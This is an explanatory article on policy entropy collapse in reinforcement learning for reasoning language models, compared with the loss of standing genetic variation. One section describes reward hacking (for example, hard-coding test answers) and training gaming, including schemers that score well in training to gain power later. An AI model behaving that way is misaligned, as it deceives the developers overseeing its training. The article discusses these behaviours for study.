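# Policy entropy collapse in reinforcement learning as depletion of standing variation

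## Reinforcement learning, policy entropy and standing variation

Policy entropy collapse is a loss of variety in a language model's outputs during reinforcement learning. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Reinforcement learning scores finished outputs and shifts those probabilities so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. After a model has learned to predict ordinary text, developers use reinforcement learning to train it to reason through problems in mathematics and programming. The training raises scores, but the model tends to settle on a few ways of answering. Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, saw variety drop sharply early in training across many runs in which nobody intervened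 to stop it.

A problem in population genetics looks similar. When selection favours some genetic variants over others, it can use up variation that the population would need when conditions change. Some published models already describe training with the replicator equation, in which a type's share grows according to how far its fitness exceeds the average. Others use the Wright–Fisher model, in which each generation is a random sample of the one before. The comparison's implications for when an AI model could begin to game its own training are inferred from these published models.

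### One training step

In reinforcement learning on maths problems, the training software prompts the model with a problem whose answer is known, and the model writes several complete solutions. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the solutions differ. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt. The model before this training is the base model. Each complete output sampled for training is a rollout. A checking program compares the rollout's final answer with the known one and returns a score, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For a programming task, it runs tests on the code instead. A score from an automatic check like this is a verifiable reward.

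A score of 1 means little on a problem that the policy always solves and a lot on one that it nearly always fails, so the next step compares the rollouts with each other. The usual method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict what score to expect. GRPO saves that expense and takes the average score of the group as its yardstick. The advantage of each rollout is

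Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, μ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the policy answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, so σ is 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The two positive advantages and the six negative ones add up to zero. Other splits of eight work out like this:

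| Correct out of 8 | μ | σ | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none wrong |

In the top and bottom rows, all eight answers are wrong or all eight are right, so every reward equals the mean. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, implementations set the advantage to zero, and the policy learns nothing from the reward on that prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved a more general result for right-or-wrong rewards. A prompt's contribution to the update is σ times the difference between two average directions of parameter change, the one that would make the correct rollouts more likely minus the one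 that would make the wrong rollouts more likely. The multiplier σ is 0.5 for an even split, 0.433 when two of the eight answers are right, and zero when all eight are right or all eight are wrong.

Unanimous groups are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. On a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Bay and Yearick put the overall share of unanimous groups of eight at 44% on a collection of 215,608 maths problems with recorded success rates.

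The training system *DAPO* (2025), built by ByteDance and university partners, discards groups whose rollouts all get the same reward and samples more prompts until the batch is full. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticizes the formula's division by σ because it gives some questions more weight than others. Without the division, the advantages in the worked example would be +0.75 and −0.25. Neither change creates a signal when all eight rollouts get the same reward.

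Finally, the software updates the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of tokens in rollouts with positive advantages and lower the probability of tokens in the rest. A clipping rule discourages large changes. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. The cycle then repeats with new prompts. In the *DAPO* experiments, each round used 16 rollouts from each of 512 prompts, or 8,192 in all.

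The reward in this set-up depends only on the final answer. If one of the two correct rollouts used algebra and the other used trial and error, both get an advantage of +1.73. A strategy here is a set of rollouts that solve a task in the same way and that training tends to strengthen or weaken together, so algebra and trial and error are different strategies. A strategy that none of the eight rollouts used has no advantage of its own. Its probability can still change, because all strategies share the same parameters, but only as a side effect of updates from the sampled rollouts.

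### Policy entropy

Policy entropy measures how undecided the policy is about the next token. If the tokens in the vocabulary have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on at some position, the entropy there is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Take a toy vocabulary of four tokens. If each has probability 0.25, then H = −4 × 0.25 × ln 0.25 = 1.39 nats, the most that four tokens allow. If one token has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the first contributes 0.030 and the others 0.046 apiece, for a total of 0.168 nats. Raising e to the power H turns the figure into an effective number of choices, which is 4 for the spread-out distribution and about 1.2 for the peaked one. A policy with all its probability on a single token has an entropy of zero.

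Researchers usually report policy entropy as an average over token positions, as Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) do in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. In entropy collapse, this average falls to near zero during training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent's training run in which it fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

*Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats entropy as a direct proxy for the diversity of the reasoning paths a model can sample. In support of this, Jin and colleagues found that models with lower entropy gave less diverse responses. But the proxy is imprecise, because average entropy reflects variety in wording as well as in method.

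Some papers, including *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), define entropy over whole outputs, summing over every possible complete answer. This entropy equals the sum of the token entropies along an answer, averaged over answers. A policy with 0.168 nats per token that writes 1,000-token answers therefore has about 168 nats over whole outputs, which is equivalent to an even choice among about 10⁷³ texts, though all of them could be the same proof in different words.

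Rare options also add little to the average entropy. A token with a probability of one in a million adds 0.000014 nats at its position, even if it is the first word of a different approach. A fall in entropy is therefore good evidence that the common alternatives are becoming rarer, but much weaker evidence about strategies that were rare to begin with.

### Standing variation and new mutation

Genes come in variants called alleles, and a variant's frequency is its share of all the copies of that gene in the population. Mutation, a random change in the DNA, creates new variants whether or not they are useful. Selection raises the frequency of variants whose carriers leave more offspring. Frequencies also change by chance, because reproduction in a finite population depends partly on luck. Biologists call these chance changes drift. A variant reaches fixation when it has replaced all the others.

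Pennings (2007), in *Models of adaptation and speciation*, illustrates adaptation with the malaria parasite. A change of one DNA letter in one of the parasite's genes can make it partially resistant to the drug pyrimethamine. When doctors introduce the drug, resistance can spread in two ways. If some parasites already carry the changed letter, selection can act on them immediately. This is adaptation from standing variation, the stock of variants present before selection begins to favour one of them. If no parasite carries the changed letter, the population has to wait for the right mutation. Breeders have traditionally assumed that the variation is already there, since their animals and crops respond to selection within a few generations, while molecular biologists have tended to assume that populations have to wait for new mutations.

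The wait is longer than it looks, because most new beneficial mutations disappear soon after they arise. Pennings works through a case in which every individual has either no offspring or two. Ordinary individuals have two with probability 0.5, and carriers of the new variant with probability 0.55, so the carriers have a 10% advantage. Let L be the chance that the descendants of a single carrier eventually die out. With probability 0.45 the carrier has no offspring and the variant is gone at once. Otherwise there are two carriers, and both of their lines have to die out. That gives

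L = 0.45 + 0.55 L²

and the solution is L = 0.82. A variant with a 10% advantage, which is enormous by biological standards, vanishes about four times in five. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that for a small advantage s the chance of survival is about 2s. The result assumes that luck in reproduction follows the standard random (Poisson) pattern, and if a few individuals have most of the offspring the chance is lower still. Most beneficial variants probably have advantages below 1%, so fewer than one in fifty would survive.

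A variant is less vulnerable to this kind of bad luck when many individuals carry it. If a hundred individuals carry a variant with a 1% advantage, and their lines survive or die independently, the chance that at least one line survives is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Hermisson and Pennings (2005), in *Soft sweeps*, compared a variant that arises as a single new copy with one that was already drifting in the population, neither useful nor harmful, before the environment changed. In a population with 50,000 copies of the gene, a variant with a 1% advantage has a 2% chance of fixation if it is new and, by their approximation, an average chance of about 64% if it was already present. With a 0.1% advantage, the figures are 0.2% and 43%, so standing variation makes the most difference, in relative terms, when the improvement is small.

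These odds apply to a variant that was harmless before the change. A previously harmful variant will be rare or absent because selection was already removing it. In that case, Hermisson and Pennings found that the chance of adapting from standing variation depends on the size of the new benefit relative to the old harm.

Barrett and Schluter (2008), in *Adaptation from standing genetic variation*, give further reasons why adaptation tends to use existing variants rather than new mutations. Existing variants are available immediately, and they spread faster because they usually start at a higher frequency. Some have already been through selection in other places or at other times, so they are more likely to be beneficial. A variant can also persist in a population without showing any effect. Barrett and Schluter suggest this may have happened with the pale coat of Florida's beach mice, which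 depends on two genes. Mice with two copies of the dark variant of one gene are dark whatever they carry at the other, so a pale variant of the second gene could have persisted among dark mainland mice without selection acting against it. When they wrote, nobody had checked whether mainland mice carry it.

*Embracing Complexity*, a 2023 review of experiments on sexually reproducing yeast, likewise concludes that existing variants respond to selection first and that new beneficial mutations are not the main driver of adaptation. These findings concern the short run. Barrett and Schluter note that large evolutionary change over the long run would be impossible without a steady supply of new mutations. The comparison with reinforcement learning is attractive in large part because a training run is short in this sense, lasting hundreds or thousands of updates.

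In the comparison, a strategy corresponds to a genetic variant, and its probability under the policy corresponds to the variant's frequency. Advantage corresponds to selection, and chance in which rollouts are sampled corresponds to drift. Fixation has only an approximate counterpart, since a language model gives every possible output some probability above zero. A strategy can still be lost in practice if its probability is so low that it would not be expected to appear even once in a whole training run. Mutation is the hardest part to match. Random sampling can put familiar steps together in a new order, and an update that makes one strategy more likely may do the same for a related one that no rollout has yet used, but neither process is much like a copying error in DNA.

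### Reward hacking, training gaming and scheming

Training can strengthen strategies that developers didn't want. Reward hacking is earning reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. If a programming task is tested on only three inputs, a model can pass by writing a program that returns three stored answers. The flaw may also lie in a reward model, a second network trained to judge outputs. *DAPO* cites reward hacking as the usual problem with reward models and checks final answers by a fixed rule instead. A fixed rule leaves fewer flaws to exploit, but a model can still exploit anything the rule fails to cover.

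A model games its training when it tries to score well by reasoning about what earns reward, whatever its further motive. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) separates two such motives. Some models might value a high score for its own sake. Others, which Carlsmith calls schemers, might want the score because doing well in training helps them, or other AI systems, gain power later. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human model that understands its own situation and is trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks.

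Training gaming therefore does not require long-term aims. A model games its training if it optimises only for its score on the current task and works out the checking program's criteria. Carlsmith points out that such a model could fake good behaviour if that raised its score.

Reward hacking and training gaming can also occur without each other. A model may find the trick with the three stored answers by chance and keep repeating it without reasoning about how the scoring works. Another model may reason about the scoring, conclude that honest work will earn the most reward, and write a good program. When the reward depends only on whether the code passes, the honest program and the hack get the same advantage, regardless of the reasoning behind them.

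Gaming the training is a strategy like algebra or trial and error, and is reinforced in the same way. It has to appear in a rollout before its reward can strengthen it directly. Early in training, the policy samples many strategies, including some unusual ones. After entropy collapses, it samples few. If training only reweights what the policy already produces, it then has little left to reweight.

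## How policy entropy falls during training, and why

Researchers disagree about what harm entropy collapse does to a model, but they mostly agree on how it unfolds. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* has the broadest measurements. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math), on mathematics and programming problems that could be checked automatically. In each round, they generated eight rollouts for each of 512 prompts and dropped any prompt whose rollouts were all right or all wrong. The default set-up included nothing to maintain entropy, not even the common penalty for moving away from the base model.

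Entropy dropped steeply at the start and then kept sinking towards zero, while accuracy on held-out problems rose quickly and then levelled off. The runs lasted 2,400 gradient steps (parameter updates). On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%, so the last two-thirds of training changed both very little.

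Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, found the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter maths model. Its entropy started at about 0.25 nats, fell sharply within 50 steps and ended near zero. The starting value is already low, equivalent to about 1.3 equally likely choices per token. Even before training begins, the model is nearly certain of most tokens in a worked solution.

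### An empirical law and its limits

Cui and colleagues found that one curve fitted the relation between entropy and accuracy in all their runs:

R = −a e^H + b

Here R is accuracy on validation problems, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each model and type of task. Under this law, accuracy rises by a fixed amount for each unit decrease in e^H, the effective number of choices per token. At zero entropy, e^H equals 1, so only one choice is left and accuracy reaches its predicted ceiling of b − a.

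Suppose a = 1 and b = 1.5. A model that starts at 0.25 nats then has an accuracy of 1.5 − e^0.25, or about 22%, and can never exceed 50%. When it has lost 73% of its entropy, its accuracy is 43% and it has made 75% of its possible gain. Accuracy is nearly linear in H at such low entropies, which is why the two percentages in the measurements are so close.

Cui and colleagues also used the law to predict later accuracy from only the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 runs. Their predictions for the next 200 steps had a typical error of 0.9% in mathematics and 1.2% in programming. For final accuracy, the errors were 0.5% and 1.9%. Three training algorithms gave the same curve for the same model, and within the Qwen2.5 family a and b changed smoothly with model size.

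Any two quantities that change quickly and then slowly will lie near some simple curve, so a good fit does not show that losing entropy causes the gain. Cui and colleagues cautioned that the law may not be universal. Other groups had seen different entropy patterns when they started from different models or trained on outputs that the policy had not generated.

Jin and colleagues later showed that accuracy can rise without a loss of entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an adjustable bonus that held entropy near its starting value. The model finished at 0.31 nats and averaged 45.4% on five maths benchmarks, up from 20.4% before training. An ordinary GRPO run finished at 0.018 nats and averaged 45.0%. Across their runs, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.89 on a programming benchmark, +0.63 on a test of following instructions, and weaker on the maths benchmarks. The ceiling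 b − a is therefore best read as the limit of one training recipe with no intervention to maintain entropy. Cui and colleagues also deny that it is an intrinsic limit of reinforcement learning.

The plateau also may not last. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, trained models from two families with five common recipes and saw accuracy drop abruptly after a long period of improvement. The law can't account for this drop, because under it accuracy can fall only if entropy rises.

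### Why entropy falls

A language model first computes a raw score for each token, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If token a has logit z_a, its probability is

p_a = e^(z_a) / Σ e^(z_b)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same number to every logit changes nothing, so only differences between logits matter. Suppose that an update changes each logit by a small amount Δz_a. The probability of token a then changes by approximately

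Δp_a ≈ p_a (Δz_a − average Δz)

where the average weights each token by its probability. A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. The changes in probability must add up to zero, and putting them into the formula for entropy leaves

ΔH ≈ −Σ Δp_a log p_a = −Cov(log p, Δz)

The covariance is positive, and entropy falls, when the tokens that were already likely get the larger boosts. If unlikely tokens get the larger boosts instead, the covariance is negative and entropy rises.

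The size of each boost depends on the advantage. In natural policy gradient, the logit of token a changes by ηA_a, where η is the learning rate and A_a is the token's advantage. In ordinary policy gradient, which is closer to what developers use, the change is ηp_aA_a, where p_a is the token's probability, so a rare token gets a smaller boost for the same advantage.

Take a policy with three possible actions whose probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The natural logarithms of these are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. Their weighted average is −0.80, so the entropy is 0.80 nats. Suppose that the first action earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing. The average reward is 0.7, and without dividing by the standard deviation the advantages are +0.3, −0.7 and −0.7. The natural-gradient covariance is

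0.7 × 0.445 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−0.808) × (−0.7) + 0.1 × (−1.501) × (−0.7) = +0.31

With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.031. Recomputing the probabilities exactly gives 0.72, 0.19 and 0.09, and entropy falls by 0.032.

If only the third action earns the reward, the advantages are −0.1, −0.1 and +0.9, the covariance is −0.15, and entropy rises by 0.015. The full set of cases looks like this:

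| Rewarded action | Covariance, natural gradient | Covariance, ordinary gradient | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (probability 0.7) | +0.31 | +0.10 | falls |
| Second (0.2) | −0.16 | −0.07 | rises |
| Third (0.1) | −0.15 | −0.03 | rises |

Each column of covariances sums to zero, apart from rounding, so if each action were right equally often, entropy would not change on average. At this level of approximation, reinforcement learning therefore does not inherently lower entropy. Entropy falls because the policy's most probable action is right more often than chance. If each action is right as often as the policy chooses it (70%, 20% and 10% of the time), the average natural-gradient covariance is +0.17.

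Cui and colleagues argue that in real models, the policy's confidence early in training is a good guide to correctness, so rewarding correct answers mostly means rewarding answers that were already likely. Their measurements fit this explanation. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B and treated each whole rollout as a single action, the covariance closely tracked the fall in entropy and stayed positive throughout. It was larger on easy prompts and smaller on hard ones, where confidence is a worse guide.

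The covariance also shrank during training. In a related finding, Jin and colleagues observed that GRPO made the model more confident in both right and wrong answers and narrowed the confidence gap between them. Entropy therefore falls more slowly as the model becomes overconfident, but by then most of it is gone.

### Which tokens do the work

To find the tokens responsible for the fall in entropy, Cui and colleagues scored each token by subtracting the batch averages from its log-probability and its advantage, then multiplying the two results. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average score was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. The higher-scoring half averaged 0.152, so the other half averaged about −0.146. The two halves nearly cancel, so the net pressure on entropy is much smaller than the contribution from either half.

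This makes the total sensitive to a few extreme tokens. The top 0.2% of tokens contribute about twice the net total, so the average would be negative without them. Two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, restrain between one token in 10,000 and one in 1,000 and greatly change the entropy curve.

The extreme tokens are probably very improbable tokens in wrong answers, rather than the confident steps in correct answers that the covariance story suggests. A log-probability cannot exceed zero, so if the batch average is about −0.3, which would be typical of a 7-billion-parameter maths run, a near-certain token is only 0.3 above average. With eight rollouts per prompt, a correct answer's advantage is at most 2.65, so such a token scores at most about 0.8. Only a very improbable token in a wrong answer can score above 5. Cui and colleagues do not draw this inference, but it follows from their formula.

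It also suggests that the score is a poor guide to individual tokens. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang et al., 2025) confirmed this by comparing the score with measured entropy changes in three models during GRPO training. The correlations were between zero and 0.05. Hao and colleagues object that the score compares every token with the batch average, as if the model were equally uncertain at every position. This objection does not apply to the derivation, because the covariance there compares alternatives at a single position.

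Their replacement uses the entropy at the token's own position. The effect of an update is proportional to the advantage times

−p(1 − p)(log p + H)

where p is the token's probability, and it is zero if the clipping rule blocks the update. This estimate had correlations of 0.39 to 0.42 with the measured changes, and rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.72. The factor p shows what the earlier score left out. A token with a probability of one in a thousand has almost no probability to redistribute, so in this formula punishing it barely affects the entropy at its position.

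The sign changes when p equals e^(−H). In the three-action example this threshold is 0.45, which only the first action exceeds. The possible cases are:

| | Token above the threshold | Token below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| In a correct rollout | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| In a wrong rollout | entropy rises | entropy falls |

Two papers on controlling entropy, *STARE* (2026) and *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026), use similar four-way divisions. Xu and colleagues summed a closely related estimate over all tokens at each step. The total was strongly negative for the first 50 steps, when measured entropy was falling rapidly, and then approached zero as entropy levelled off.

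Entropy can thus fall because training rewards common tokens in correct answers or because it punishes rare tokens in wrong ones. Jin and colleagues separated these two causes by training on one sign of advantage at a time. Entropy ended at 0.015 nats with only positive and zero advantages, and at 0.884 nats with only negative and zero ones. Hao and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran this comparison. Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main source of collapse. They argue that the policy samples common tokens most often, so rewarding sampled tokens makes the common ones even more common, while punishing sampled tokens spreads probability to the alternatives.

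Sampling frequency alone cannot explain the experimental result. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) derives how reinforcing a single sampled token changes entropy, including the effect of the probability it takes from all the others. In the three-action example, the change is −0.14 for the first action, +0.33 for the second and +0.32 for the third, per unit of advantage and learning rate. The policy samples the first action most often, but each rare action has a larger effect, and the three effects sum to zero when weighted by the actions' probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Rewarding every action equally would therefore leave entropy unchanged on average, however uneven the sampling.

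Because probabilities add up to 1, making correct answers more likely has the same average effect as making wrong answers less likely. With small steps and fresh rollouts, training only on correct answers or only on wrong ones should therefore push the policy in the same average direction on any given prompt. The gap between 0.015 and 0.884 must come from something else. The two schemes weight easy and hard prompts differently, and the theory also leaves out repeated updates on the same rollouts and the parameters that all prompts share. None of these experiments shows which of these factors matters most.

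Zhang and colleagues also found that a small fraction of updates accounts for much of the total effect on entropy. Among the tokens with the strongest effects, those that raised entropy were often connecting words such as "and", "that" and "first". Those that lowered it included "find", "values" and "final", which occur as a solution nears its answer. When they kept only the entropy-lowering updates, reward rose quickly at first, but entropy fell and later exploration suffered. When they kept only the entropy-raising updates, the model preserved variety but learned less. Much of the early improvement evidently comes from the same updates that lower entropy.

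Variety in wording can be partly separated from variety in content. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) proves that if the vocabulary is divided into two groups, such as words that structure the text and words that carry its content, the covariance splits exactly into three parts. One part of the change in entropy arises within each group, and the third comes from probability moving between the groups.

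### Reused rollouts and narrow data

Generating rollouts is slow, so developers often split each batch into smaller portions and update the model once per portion. After the first update, the remaining rollouts come from a slightly outdated policy, and updates on them are called off-policy. Jin and colleagues found that final entropy was 0.118 nats with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. Under a looser clipping rule, entropy rose instead, and extra updates made it rise faster. Off-policy updates thus seem to amplify whichever trend is already present.

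Entropy can collapse without multiple updates per batch. Xu and colleagues compared eight updates per batch with one, and the two entropy curves were almost identical. However, the single-update training, which was strictly on-policy, used a learning rate 2.83 times as high as the standard set-up, so each update moved the model further. Jin and colleagues kept the learning rate settings fixed, so part of the difference they found may reflect the larger number of updates.

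Models trained on less varied data also ended with lower entropy. When Jin and colleagues cut their set of about 17,000 maths problems to 616, final entropy fell from 0.118 nats to 0.029 with randomly selected problems and to 0.024 with similar ones. The number of problems affected entropy much more than their similarity did, and at one intermediate size the more similar set ended with higher entropy. The model trained on 616 similar problems averaged 45.1% on the maths benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for the model trained on the full set.

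### Two logged agent runs

The same decline occurred outside mathematics, in the search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps. *What Broke & Why*, a book of training logs by Luv Verma, describes the agent as a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. This first version had no control on entropy. Its effective choices per token fell from 1.21 to 1.07. This small difference compounds when an agent writes hundreds of tokens.

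According to Verma, probability concentrated on the agent's habitual search queries and first guesses, so the rollouts in each group came to resemble one another. Similar rollouts earned similar rewards, which gave GRPO a weaker and weaker training signal. Training continued without any error message, but the agent stopped improving. The start and end values come from the logs, but the published curve between them is interpolated, and the order of events is Verma's interpretation.

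This run would probably count as a collapse even under the stricter definition in *Long-MDR* (2026), a paper on research agents that take 75 or more turns. Entropy should fall as an agent becomes confident in useful behaviour, so *Long-MDR* defines collapse as a sustained fall in entropy that coincides with a plateau in reward.

A second run in Verma's book fits the covariance account less well. A 14-billion-parameter model was trained to fix software bugs and rewarded only when the tests passed. Its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 nats in about 30 steps, and it ended up writing outputs of about four tokens. Successes were sparse, so confidence and correctness were very unlikely to be closely aligned, and Cui and colleagues found weaker downward pressure on entropy in hard problems. Yet entropy collapsed much faster than in the first run. Verma attributes the collapse to the sparse reward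 combined with updating all of the model's parameters. The run suggests that entropy can also collapse when a model is not converging on anything useful.

### Shared parameters

The derivations above assume a tabular softmax policy, in which training can adjust the logit of each token in each context independently, as if the model were a lookup table. Xu and colleagues make this assumption because the exact change in a large network is intractable. Hao and colleagues' correction to the token score still relies on it.

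In a real network, all contexts share the same parameters, so an update aimed at one token also changes the probabilities of many others. When Jin and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics, its uncertainty about the text of instruction-following prompts also fell, though less than for maths prompts. This may be one reason even the better token-level estimate correlates with the measured changes at only about 0.4.

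Huang and colleagues describe these side effects directly. For each rollout i, let U_i be the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the rollout more likely. Reinforcing rollout j with advantage A_j then changes the log-probability of rollout i by approximately

η A_j (U_i · U_j)

Rewarding one rollout makes the other more likely if the product of the two gradients is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Huang and colleagues collected correct solutions to maths problems from a 7-billion-parameter model and had a second model sort them by method. Pairs of solutions using the same method were much more positively coupled than pairs using different methods, which were weakly or negatively coupled. Rewarding an algebraic solution can therefore make trial and error less likely, even when trial and error also works.

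Coupling also extends across problems. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) analyses training without an answer key, in which the model's own outputs supply the reward. One component of the coupling drives collapse by moving every problem towards the same answer, while another protects against it by sharpening each problem towards its own answer. Their strength under verifiable rewards is a separate question.

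Shared parameters may also explain why restraining so few tokens has such a large effect. In the derivation by Zhang and colleagues, an update changes the logit of a sampled token with probability p by ηA(1 − p). The factor 1 − p is 0.001 when p is 0.999 and 0.999 when p is 0.001, so it is almost a thousand times as large for the rare token. In a lookup table, that large push on a rare token would affect only one position and hardly change its entropy, but in a network it changes parameters that every other position uses.

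## The view that training uses up a fixed stock of strategies

One interpretation of the fall in entropy is that reinforcement learning uses up a fixed stock of strategies. The base model starts with some common strategies and some rare ones, and training makes the successful ones more common at the expense of the others without adding any. Improvement slows as the differences between strategies disappear, and the trained model has fewer alternatives left if the task or the reward changes. Several groups have mathematically derived parts of the parallel between this process and the depletion of standing variation.

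### Selection multiplies what is already there

Written for strategies, the replicator equation is

dp_a/dt = p_a (R_a − R̄)

where p_a is the probability that the policy uses strategy a, R_a is the average reward of that strategy and R̄ is the average reward of the whole policy. A strategy's share grows in proportion to the share it already has, times its reward above the average.

An idealised policy-gradient update gives the same equation. Natural policy gradient changes the logit of strategy a by η(R_a − R̄), the learning rate times the advantage. These changes average to zero over the policy, so when they are small, the softmax formula gives Δp_a ≈ ηp_a(R_a − R̄), which is one small step of the replicator equation. The derivation treats each strategy as a single option with its own logit and assumes enough rollouts to average out luck.

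Suppose three strategies have shares of 50%, 30% and 20% and give the right answer 60%, 80% and 10% of the time. The policy's accuracy is 56%. With η = 0.1, one step changes the shares to 50.2%, 30.7% and 19.1%, and accuracy rises to 56.6%. A fourth strategy that always gives the right answer but starts with a share of zero would gain 0.1 × 0 × 0.44 = 0 in that step, and its share would stay at zero however long training continued.

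The rise of 0.6 points equals η times the variance in accuracy between the strategies (0.1 × 0.060). The geneticist R. A. Fisher published a version of this result for natural populations in 1930. The result is the best formal argument for treating variation as a stock, because improvement comes entirely from differences in success between existing strategies and stops when those differences are gone.

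Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the replicator equation for GRPO when each update carries a penalty for moving far from the current policy. They conclude that training can reweight the reasoning paths in a base model but cannot reliably extend them. They also tested the selection part of the equation on a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to write Python programs. Their equations depend mainly on J, the chance that the checker passes a correct program minus the chance that it passes a wrong one. Correct strategies should gain when J is positive and lose when it is negative. They varied J by randomly flipping the checker's verdicts. Accuracy started at about 12.8%, and after 1,410 steps it was 20.8% with a perfect checker, 13.4% at J = 0 and 0.16% at J = −0.1. Selection evidently works in the predicted direction, but accuracy doesn't measure how the variety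 of strategies changed.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a visible stock of strategies by fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter model on transcripts from two invented characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. Each answer begins with the character's name. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

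They then used reinforcement learning on 480 prompts labelled A and rewarded only correct answers. The probability of Alice rose to nearly 1. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, although the questions were otherwise identical. The original model had scored 65% before any of this training, so the reinforcement learning recovered an ability the model already had. Other models showed the same qualitative pattern, including one with 27 billion parameters. This is the clearest demonstration of selection on existing variation and the resulting loss of accuracy when the task changes, but the researchers had built the two alternatives into the model and made them easy to tell apart.

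### What happens to strategies that work equally well

Training is meant to eliminate wrong strategies, so only the loss of working strategies matters for the fixed-stock view. The replicator equation does not explain this loss, because two strategies with the same reward grow at the same rate and keep their ratio.

*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) shows that the outcome depends on the algorithm. It treats training as movement through the space of all probability distributions over complete outputs. GRPO gives every correct output the same score, so correct outputs are what population geneticists call neutral variants, and their frequencies relative to one another do not change.

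The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), which Zelikman, Wu and Goodman introduced in 2022, behaves differently in their analysis. In STaR, a model writes solutions, a filter discards those with wrong answers, and the developers fine-tune the model on the rest. If p_a and p_b are the probabilities of two correct outputs and ρ is the total probability of all correct outputs, then

d/dt log(p_a/p_b) = (p_a − p_b)/ρ

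The more common output gains probability at the other's expense, which widens the gap and speeds up the gain. Any initial lead therefore grows until one output has all the probability, which Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar call winner-takes-all. They also analyse direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, and find that it pushes correct outputs towards equal probability. Their theorem covers only these three algorithms, so it does not imply that training on a score always destroys variety.

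The STaR result depends on how the fine-tuning is modeled. If 60% of the correct solutions use algebra and the model learns to reproduce its training set exactly, 60% of its correct solutions will use algebra in the next round too, apart from sampling noise. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar instead score each correct output by its share of the total probability of correct outputs, which builds in an advantage for common outputs.

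The GRPO result is also open to dispute. Rad and colleagues find winner-takes-all under GRPO too, because they model the update as ordinary policy gradient, which gives rarer options smaller boosts. Suppose a policy fails half the time, uses algebra for 30% of its answers and trial and error for 20%, and both methods always work. Each method has an advantage of +1. Natural gradient raises both logits by η, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 3 to 2. Ordinary gradient raises them by 0.3η and 0.2η, because the policy samples algebra more often, so the ratio shifts toward algebra. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the same happens in their mixtures, where, among equally good components, those that start with more weight gain weight relative to the others.

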